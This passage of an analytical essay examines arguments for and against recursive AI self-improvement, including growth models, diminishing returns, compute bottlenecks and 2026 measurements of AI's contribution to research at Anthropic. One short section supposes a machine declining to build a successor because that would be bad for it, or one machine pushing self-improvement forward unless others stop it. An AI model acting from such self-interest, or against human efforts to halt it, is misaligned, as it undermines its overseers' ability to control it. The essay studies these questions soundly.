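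The table compares three ways the gains might go. It gives the ability of the latest machine as a multiple of the starting level.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | Gains of 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
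| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

If each generation's gain is half the one before, the total never passes about 1.21. Yet every machine in that series is more intelligent than its designer and could build something its designer couldn't. Good's statement that such a machine "could design even better machines" is therefore true at every step, even though the machines' intelligence never passes that limit.

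In the last column, ability can in principle grow without limit, but the machines would need more than 600 generations to double the starting ability and about 60 billion billion to multiply it by a hundred. An unlimited series may therefore be useless in practice, while a limited one may still produce large gains. If the first gain is 100% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, ability levels off at about 3,500 times its starting level. The practical result depends on how large the first gains are and how quickly the gains shrink.

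### Getting past the human level

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, More doubted the first step, from AI to AI+. People already have human-level intelligence, he wrote, yet cognitive scientists haven't raised it, so he saw no reason to expect a human-level machine to do better. A machine might think much faster than one person, but people can also divide a problem among a large research community. He didn't think extra speed would make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. But he accepted that a superintelligence, once it existed, should find it easier to build something even more intelligent.

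Chalmers's idea of an extendible method partly answers More's objection. Programmers can pause software, change a million connections, test the result and restore the old version if it is worse, but a neuroscientist can't do this with her own brain. People's failure to improve their own brains may therefore show only that brains are hard to modify. The objection is stronger if the first human-level machine is a copied brain that nobody understands. Chalmers concedes that copying alone wouldn't lead to AI+, although he thinks experiments on the copies might.

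Chislenko made a related point about computing power. Suppose engineers can model the intelligence of a small insect today and have a million times more memory and speed in forty years. He wrote that they would only get "a lot of very fast insects", unless someone also found better ways to design minds. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects intelligence to follow from hardware alone, but it doesn't apply to Chalmers's argument, which doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. Chislenko's example also works better for a fixed program than for one that learns. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained language models with much the same methods on more computing power and data, and the larger models have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked.

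Other critics have argued that machines can't exceed their makers at all. The engineer Igor Aleksander claimed that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design something more intelligent. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a different route from human intelligence. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who works on logic and AI, based his argument on the theory of computation. No ordinary computer can solve certain problems, however long it runs, and he argued that an ordinary computer could never create a machine that solves them. But a machine doesn't have to solve those problems to be more intelligent than a person. If brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class, and Bringsjord's argument doesn't show that Einstein is near the upper limit of intelligence for that class.

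Humans may be at or near the highest intelligence possible, or just below a gap that nobody can cross. Chalmers considers both unlikely, because evolution would have had to reach such a limit only recently. A designer can also try a different kind of mind, while evolution can only make small changes to existing animals. His reasoning supports the idea that intelligence above the human level is possible, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to reach.

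### Do improvements get harder to find?

Hanson objected in 1998 that each further improvement should be harder, because engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. He thought that many people imagined a single engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, then using its extra intelligence to do it again, with the task always equally hard. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of another year of schooling eventually falls. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly over the twentieth century, but they rose steadily instead of accelerating. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law didn't speed up, because the chips became harder to design.

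In the email discussion in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Yudkowsky argued that past progress had come from "constant, unenhanced minds", so it was a poor guide to what would happen once technology improved the minds themselves. Sullivan replied that the minds hadn't really been constant, because engineers were already using earlier chips to design each new one.

I think both were partly right. Design software took over many of the engineers' tasks, but people still had to do the rest, which limited how much the software could help. A machine that also did the rest would remove that limit, and no past case quite matches such a machine. But it would still face harder and harder problems. Hanson asked whether many computer researchers in 1700 could have made much progress. They probably couldn't have, because they would have had no electronics and very little of the science behind it.

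Thorstad (2024) supports Hanson's objection with data in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. Stricter safety rules account for part of that fall, but research has become less productive in other fields too. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

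Thorstad grants that machines could cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge. But he thinks improvements would still get harder to find, because the difficulty lies in the problems, no matter who works on them. That is true, but smarter designers can also solve harder problems. The series continues only if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder.

Chips that doubled their transistor counts every two years from 1971 to 2014 went through about 21 doublings, so if research productivity fell eighteenfold, each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling made them at least 14% more productive as researchers, they could keep up with the increasing difficulty. A 14% gain from a doubling is far less than proportionate, so diminishing returns don't necessarily stop a series of improvements. But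 doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't make an AI twice as intelligent, or necessarily even 14% better at research.

Thorstad's other objections are about bottlenecks and physical limits. If designers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Building power stations and chip factories may be the slow part. A bottleneck delays the next machine, but it ends the series only if nobody can ever get around it. Physical laws, however, set limits that no designer can remove. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out an infinite series, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the limit.

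Thorstad is mainly arguing against sustained, accelerating growth. He calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which he considers far too slow for an intelligence explosion. It is also slower than Chalmers expects, since he thinks the step from AI+ to AI++ will take decades at most. But growth at that rate would still produce minds a thousand times more intelligent than the first, so someone can accept much of Thorstad's case against an explosion and still expect machines to become far more intelligent.

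### How strong is the case for proportionality?

Thorstad's best point may be that the proportionality thesis has little positive support. Chalmers suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence could lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10% in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Turing's fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person seems to have let him design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important.

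Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that the thirtieth generation of machines would find improvements as easily as the first. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing. Because the early computers couldn't design anything, the example doesn't include even one full round of a designer building a better designer.

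Yudkowsky has used human evolution to argue that the returns to intelligence need not fall quickly. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for a couple of million years, so the extra intelligence presumably remained worth the extra food that larger brains needed. This is some evidence against a sharp limit just above the level of apes. But selection favors surviving and having children, and our ancestors could get much better at both without getting any better at designing minds. They also didn't design their descendants, as the machines in this series would.

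The evidence makes several rounds of improvement plausible once machines can do the work of AI researchers, but it gives no reason to expect the gains to stay at 10%, or at any other fixed rate, for dozens of rounds.

### The environment as a limit

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet denied that a mind can increase its intelligence by redesigning itself. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the current limit on human intelligence is the environment, and that people keep much of their intelligence outside their heads, in their civilization. If so, a better brain alone would achieve less than Good expected. Mind Matters (2018), a website that covers AI, reports that he expects human intelligence to keep increasing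 as civilization and AI advance, but only linearly.

Much of this is surely right. A child with Newton's brain who grew up without mathematics wouldn't have discovered calculus alone. But Chalmers had already answered similar objections by pointing out that people can build in the missing parts. They can give a machine a robot body, put it among other intelligent machines and, as they already do, train it on what people have written. That training gives it the culture people already have. To go further, the machines would have to add to that culture, and some of the knowledge they would need can only come from experiments.

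Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the rapid improvement of programs that play the board game Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. So at least one environment didn't hold a machine back for long, and the machine didn't need centuries of human Go culture. But a Go program, like a chess program, can practise without waiting for experiments in the outside world. The example also shows fast learning rather than recursion, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because the program didn't design its successor.

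Chollet's view also suggests a different kind of series. If civilization is the intelligent system, it has been improving itself for thousands of years, since people use what they know to find out more. Hanson had already used a similar idea in a commentary on Chalmers's argument. He argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising test scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that test scores rising by three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but nowhere near AI++. He considered cultural development more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to reach AI++ within centuries either.

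### Would the machines choose to continue?

Even if every machine could build a better one, one of them might not. Chalmers thinks this is the most likely way for the series to end. People might ban further work, or build machines that don't want successors. A machine might also conclude that a more intelligent successor would be bad for it, which is close to Good's worry about selfish machines.

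One machine that strongly wanted to create more intelligent machines might be enough to continue the series, if nobody stopped it. Chalmers thinks it might well succeed if it were the first AI+. If it came later, other machines might already be powerful enough to stop it. Governments could also try to stop the process, but cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point told Chalmers they didn't expect their government to try, for much the same reason Vinge had given.

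### What does "more intelligent" measure?

All these arguments treat intelligence as a quantity, and its growth can look fast or slow depending on the scale. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose machines' scores double each generation, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If a researcher counts doublings instead, the same machines gain one point each generation, and each gain is a smaller percentage of the total. The proportionality thesis therefore appears to hold on the first scale and fail on the second. For this reason, Chalmers limits his argument to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

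The same problem affects some of Thorstad's evidence. He cites research finding that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. He adds that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Under the standard formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Linear growth in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning, so the chess results don't clearly show diminishing returns. Thorstad's doubt about the 33 million is harder to answer, because nobody has a scale for measuring how many times more intelligent computers have become.

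The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter a great deal. He also restated his argument without using intelligence, relying instead on some ability, which he calls G, that helps a system create other systems with more of it. Programming might be such an ability. Suppose that human programmers score 100 and can build a program that scores 110. If the highest score a programmer can build into a new program always rises at least in proportion to its own score, the new program can build one that scores 121, and so on. Chalmers calls an ability like this self-amplifying.

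That explains growth in only one ability, G. To reach conclusions about science, persuasion or anything else, Chalmers adds a second ability, H, and assumes that a large enough increase in G will always bring some increase in H. H can grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold improvement in scientific ability required a thousandfold improvement in programming ability, programming gains of 10% per generation would produce it in 73 generations, compared with 49 if both abilities grew at the same rate.

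The argument therefore still works if intelligence is not a single quantity, but it needs separate evidence for each ability that matters. Machines that program well may build better programmers for many generations without the new machines getting much better at running a company or judging what people want. Chalmers replies that they might still be able to build other machines that are good at those things. That is plausible for abilities that a programmer can test automatically, such as proving theorems, but less so for political judgement, where it may take years to tell a good decision from a bad one.

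## How fast could self-improvement go, and could it reach infinity?

A series of ever better machines might take centuries or only months to build, depending on how long each machine needs to produce the next. If those times shrink quickly enough, then in a simple calculation the machines' ability passes every finite level before a definite date. Hardly anyone expects this of real machines, but the reasons it would fail show what limits the speed of self-improvement.

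### Infinity in four years

On 18 September 1998, in the email discussion among Finney and colleagues, Hanson quoted a passage by Yudkowsky as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Suppose computers as capable as human engineers take over making computers faster, and doubling the speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years of their own time but only one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never exceeds 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published much the same arithmetic in 1985.

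Hanson asked whose thinking determines the doubling time for computers. If everyone's thinking matters, computers should have improved faster as the world's population tripled after 1930, but the doubling times had not followed the population. If only hardware developers' thinking matters, the doubling time should have fallen proportionally as their number grew, and he did not think it had. He also did not expect that doubling their number next year would halve it.

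Hanson's comparison understates what extra speed would do, because adding researchers isn't quite the same as making them faster. If each line of a proof depends on the line before, a person who thinks ten times as fast can write it ten times as fast, but ten people can't. The comparison does expose the weakest assumption in the passage, that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback. He wrote that, as a forecast, it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever or that the machines would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the pace it described was too slow, since it left out new kinds of hardware and any improvement in the quality of thought. He expected the singularity between an hour and a year after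 someone built a machine with superhuman scientific and technological ability. Sullivan saw no reason why the feedback should be explosive instead of exponential.

### The growth equation

One equation covers both of Sullivan's possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A measures the machines' ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much a gain in ability speeds up the next gain. When A doubles, growth becomes 2^p times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes 2/2^p times as long as the one before.

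If p is 1, every doubling takes equally long, so growth is exponential. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential but never stops. In Yudkowsky's illustration, p is 2, and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

A little algebra gives the date when A would reach infinity. If the first doubling takes time T, and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, the total time is S = T + qT + q²T + .... Everything after the first T is the whole series multiplied by q, so S = T + qS, which gives S = T/(1 − q). With T = 2 years and q = ½, S is four years. The formula works only if q is less than 1, which means p has to be greater than 1. Otherwise the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, and A is finite on every date.

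The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes two years.

| p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 45 years | Never |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 32 days | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 34 hours | 4 years |

The date would be about 290 years away at p = 1.01 but would never come at p = 0.99. Nobody can measure p that precisely, so a forecaster whose estimate is near 1 can't tell which kind of long-run growth to expect.

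The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces recent accounts of what p stands for in real research to a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, so with the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β (beta). If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently its software uses them, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The percentage growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2^λ/2^β, which makes p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that extra researchers help more than the increasing difficulty hurts.

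Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency twice. For transistors, each doubling required 14% more effort, which makes r about 5. No explosion followed, because an r above 1 produces acceleration only when the improved product does the research, and more transistors did not mean more engineers.

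*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates for AI software by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today in about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

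In these models, growth in A lets a company run more copies of the same AI researcher, without making each copy more intelligent. Ord therefore suggests calling an explosion in A a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the equation doesn't account for the possibility that a million copies of a mediocre researcher might all miss the same idea.

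### Why the steps would have to shrink to nothing

In the growth equation, every gain in ability immediately speeds up research. Real improvements arrive in steps, because a machine can't help design the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether ability can reach infinity.

If every generation takes at least a day, at most 3,653 generations fit into the next ten years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end, however large the gains were. The same is true if the minimum is a second. If A started at 2 and squared itself once a year, it would go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it would have 309 digits. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A would never become infinite.

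According to Ord's theorem, reaching infinity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them, and that A eventually passes every finite level. Generation times can fall towards zero without meeting the first condition. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand generations take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the times fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many generations take less than 20 months. Moravec had found this threshold in his own equations, in which machines reach infinity if their speed grows in proportion to the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows in proportion to the number itself.

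If generation times are short enough, A could become infinite even if each generation added less than the one before, as long as the gains added up without limit. So a forecast of infinity depends mainly on the claim that engineers, or machines, can keep shortening the cycle forever.

Yudkowsky's illustration includes that claim, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The next table adds a minimum time for each doubling. It gives the machines' speed as a multiple of their starting speed, counting only completed doublings.

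| Years from the start | No minimum | At least three months | At least one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | | 512 | 16 |
| 10 | | 537 million | 512 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, the machines complete nine doublings in five years. The first three take 3.5 years and the other six take 1.5. After the first three, growth is exponential, at four doublings a year, so it no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. If the minimum is one year, nine doublings take ten years.

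Chan and colleagues report that training runs for new AI models can take three months or more, and consider these runs the most significant source of delay in self-improvement. Developers can get around this delay by improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. An AI can also rewrite the software that surrounds it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, though Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. By contrast, developing a successor to today's machines for printing chips takes decades.

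Ord also identifies a narrow range of smooth equations in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In the best-known one, A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from one another. Kurzweil preferred this equation for the same reason in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Such growth is a special case in smooth models, but it becomes the normal result of strong feedback once Ord takes generation times into account.

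This makes early signs hard to interpret. A measure of AI ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would still be finite on every date if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points. Yet an observer of those three months might think that infinity was only months away. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach infinity, because that also depends on parts of the curve not yet observed.

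A few measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. For example, if an AI system became perfectly reliable, the average time it worked before making a mistake would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. Ord thinks the same applies to the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR uses to track AI progress. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like those in METR's test, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

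Finite growth can still be fast enough to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate whether the feedback already sustains itself. It first separates terms that people often use interchangeably. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output becomes part of tomorrow's input, which is true of most technologies. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, whether or not anyone lets it. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in finite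 time, a much stronger claim than most writers intend.

Their basic model has two loops. In the first, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the second, the existing algorithms directly affect how hard it is to find the next ones. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the two results. Acceleration sustains itself if this total, which is the p of the growth equation, is more than 1.

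Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms by 0.2%. That loop has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the percentage growth rate gradually falls. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers, so that 0.2 rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. A small change in one link can therefore determine whether growth slows or accelerates, and the strengths may change as AI improves.

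To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and the total research effort behind it have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort produces about 1% more efficiency. In Epoch's data, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by about 2.7, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

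The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, but sustaining the loop would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and that the gain in engineering tasks is larger than the gain in research as a whole. They infer that the loops are not yet strong enough, but are getting stronger.

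Their conclusion about the recent past is reasonable, but two features of the calculation make it a weak guide to the present. First, it averages over 16 points that were probably not equally useful. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, each recent point brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Second, the threshold assumes that 1% more effort yields 1% more efficiency. If it yielded 1.9%, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the average of 9% would exceed it. Different studies count research effort differently, so the two figures may not be comparable, but the answer depends on quantities that nobody outside the laboratories can measure well.

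A second model by Cunningham and colleagues distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI research might speed up enormously while AI became only slightly better at running a hospital. They also expect growth spurts, which end when the procedures that AI can't speed up become the bottleneck. In a third model, more capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. That loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak, but it runs more slowly because companies have to raise funds and build data centres.

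### More copies or more abilities

Standard models also treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing).

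In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the same workforce is spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and both have to be more than 1. For efficiency, he estimates that AI has been doing about 2.5 times as much work each year with the same computing power, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The return is 1.07, barely enough, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were more than 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He warns that this is not the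 probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data come from past AI development.

The capability figure is less certain than its size suggests. Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and that longer tasks are rarer in a regular pattern, which he estimates from 96 tasks in METR's test. On these assumptions, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so three doublings would leave only about 6% of it. But METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most. The work that holds research up longest may be choosing a direction for the next two years, and results on short programming tasks are weak evidence of how soon AI could do that.

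Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Estimates of how fast it improves range from about 9% a year to more than tripling each year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because they estimate whether AI contributes enough to research now, while he asks whether progress would eventually sustain itself if efficiency and capability kept responding to research effort as they have in recent years. In his model, progress that accelerates in this way also reaches infinity in finite time, because he uses smooth equations without a generation time. If each generation takes some minimum time, Ord's theorem implies that progress can still accelerate but can't reach infinity in finite time.

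### Can thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli counts only the computing needed to run AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments. This may be the most important omission, because AI researchers test new ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace experiments. If better planning lets researchers learn as much from fewer tests, thinking and computing are substitutes, and an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If every idea needs its own large test, the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, and extra researchers soon stop helping. An explosion would then happen only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced,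 in which case human researchers could produce one without AI.

One study examined what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee. In the study's first model, every 1% change in the relative price was associated with a change of about 2.6% in computing per employee, so computing and employees were strong substitutes.

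Their second model takes account of the growing size of AI models. It assumes that an experiment is useful only if it is nearly as large as the latest models, so it counts how many experiments of that size a company can afford. The cost of each one rose faster than the cost of researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate was −0.10, where zero means that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

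The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu estimated research computing from a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio was the same across companies and years, but nobody knows whether it was. Whitfill and Wu note that variation in the ratio could badly distort the second estimate, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. However, if the first model were right, adding the size of training runs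 to the calculation should not have affected the results, yet it changed them greatly.

The disagreement is about how much people can learn from small experiments. If a test at one-thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a company that can afford one full-sized experiment can run a thousand small ones instead. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and more research might improve the predictions. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on the size of the models. If future improvements are like that, they will be worth much less without more computing. Cunningham and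 colleagues suggest instead that companies found methods suited to large models because they were building large models and had no reason to look for others.

A limit on experiments could prevent an explosion even if extra researchers can partly make up for it. Suppose that, with the number of experiments fixed, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much useful research. That halves the returns to research effort, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r becomes 0.6 to 0.95, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving some randomly chosen teams more computing and others more researchers, which could teach the laboratories a great deal. They admit that this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much each would help.

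### What physical limits imply

The world has a finite number of chips and a finite amount of energy, so the growth equation has to fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often accurately describes the start of a process that some limit later flattens into an S-shaped curve. The growth equation may likewise fit well for years and across an enormous range of ability before it fails.

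Ord lists several kinds of ceiling on self-improvement, and the lowest one sets the limit. A perfect silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and a perfect neural network may fall far short of the best possible program for the same chip. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Growth beyond the solar system has to be slow, because machines that spread through space in every direction at a constant speed would control a volume that grows with the cube of time. This rate corresponds to p = ⅔ in the growth equation, so each doubling of their resources would take longer than the one before.

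None of this establishes how far above the human level the ceilings are, and a distant ceiling does little to slow progress toward it. Suppose physics allows computers to become a million times faster, which is about 20 doublings. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the machines reach that limit about two minutes before the four years are up. If each doubling takes at least three months, they reach it after seven years and nine months, and a ceiling a thousand times higher would add only another two and a half years.

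Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. At first AI would improve exponentially at the pace human researchers set. As machines took over the research and generation times fell, growth would become faster than exponential. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than at first, until ability approached a ceiling and levelled off. The explosion could also end well below any physical limit if the machines ran short of data or became too complicated to improve.

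## How much are AI systems now improving AI?

Models of self-improvement depend on how much AI contributes to AI research, and until recently hardly anyone outside the AI companies had a figure for this. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published their own measurements, and in November an outside group described what it had seen inside Anthropic. AI clearly makes the researchers at these companies faster. It also carries out some research tasks by itself, though people still choose the problems and step in when many of the longer attempts go wrong. Nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating if the companies stopped adding people and chips, as it would in a self-sustaining loop. A measurement that supports one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

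### Counting code and tasks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. In it, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much faster the work became. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If the team now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, the output is the same and the engineers have time for something else. If the team still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the output is five times as large. Claude's share is 80% in both cases. Writing code is also only one part of research. Someone still has to decide what to test, wait for the experiment to finish and work out what the result means. More code also gives reviewers more to check.

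In September Anthropic published an index that covers its AI research more broadly. It measures the share of the work that Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is too high if Claude tends to overrate what it has done. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that in the same data Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none of them fully autonomously; even when Claude leads, a person still decides what the work is for.

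### How fast Anthropic is moving

Both of these shares could rise without research going any faster, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR's staff spent 11 weeks on. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they read internal data on staffing, the computing used for training, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

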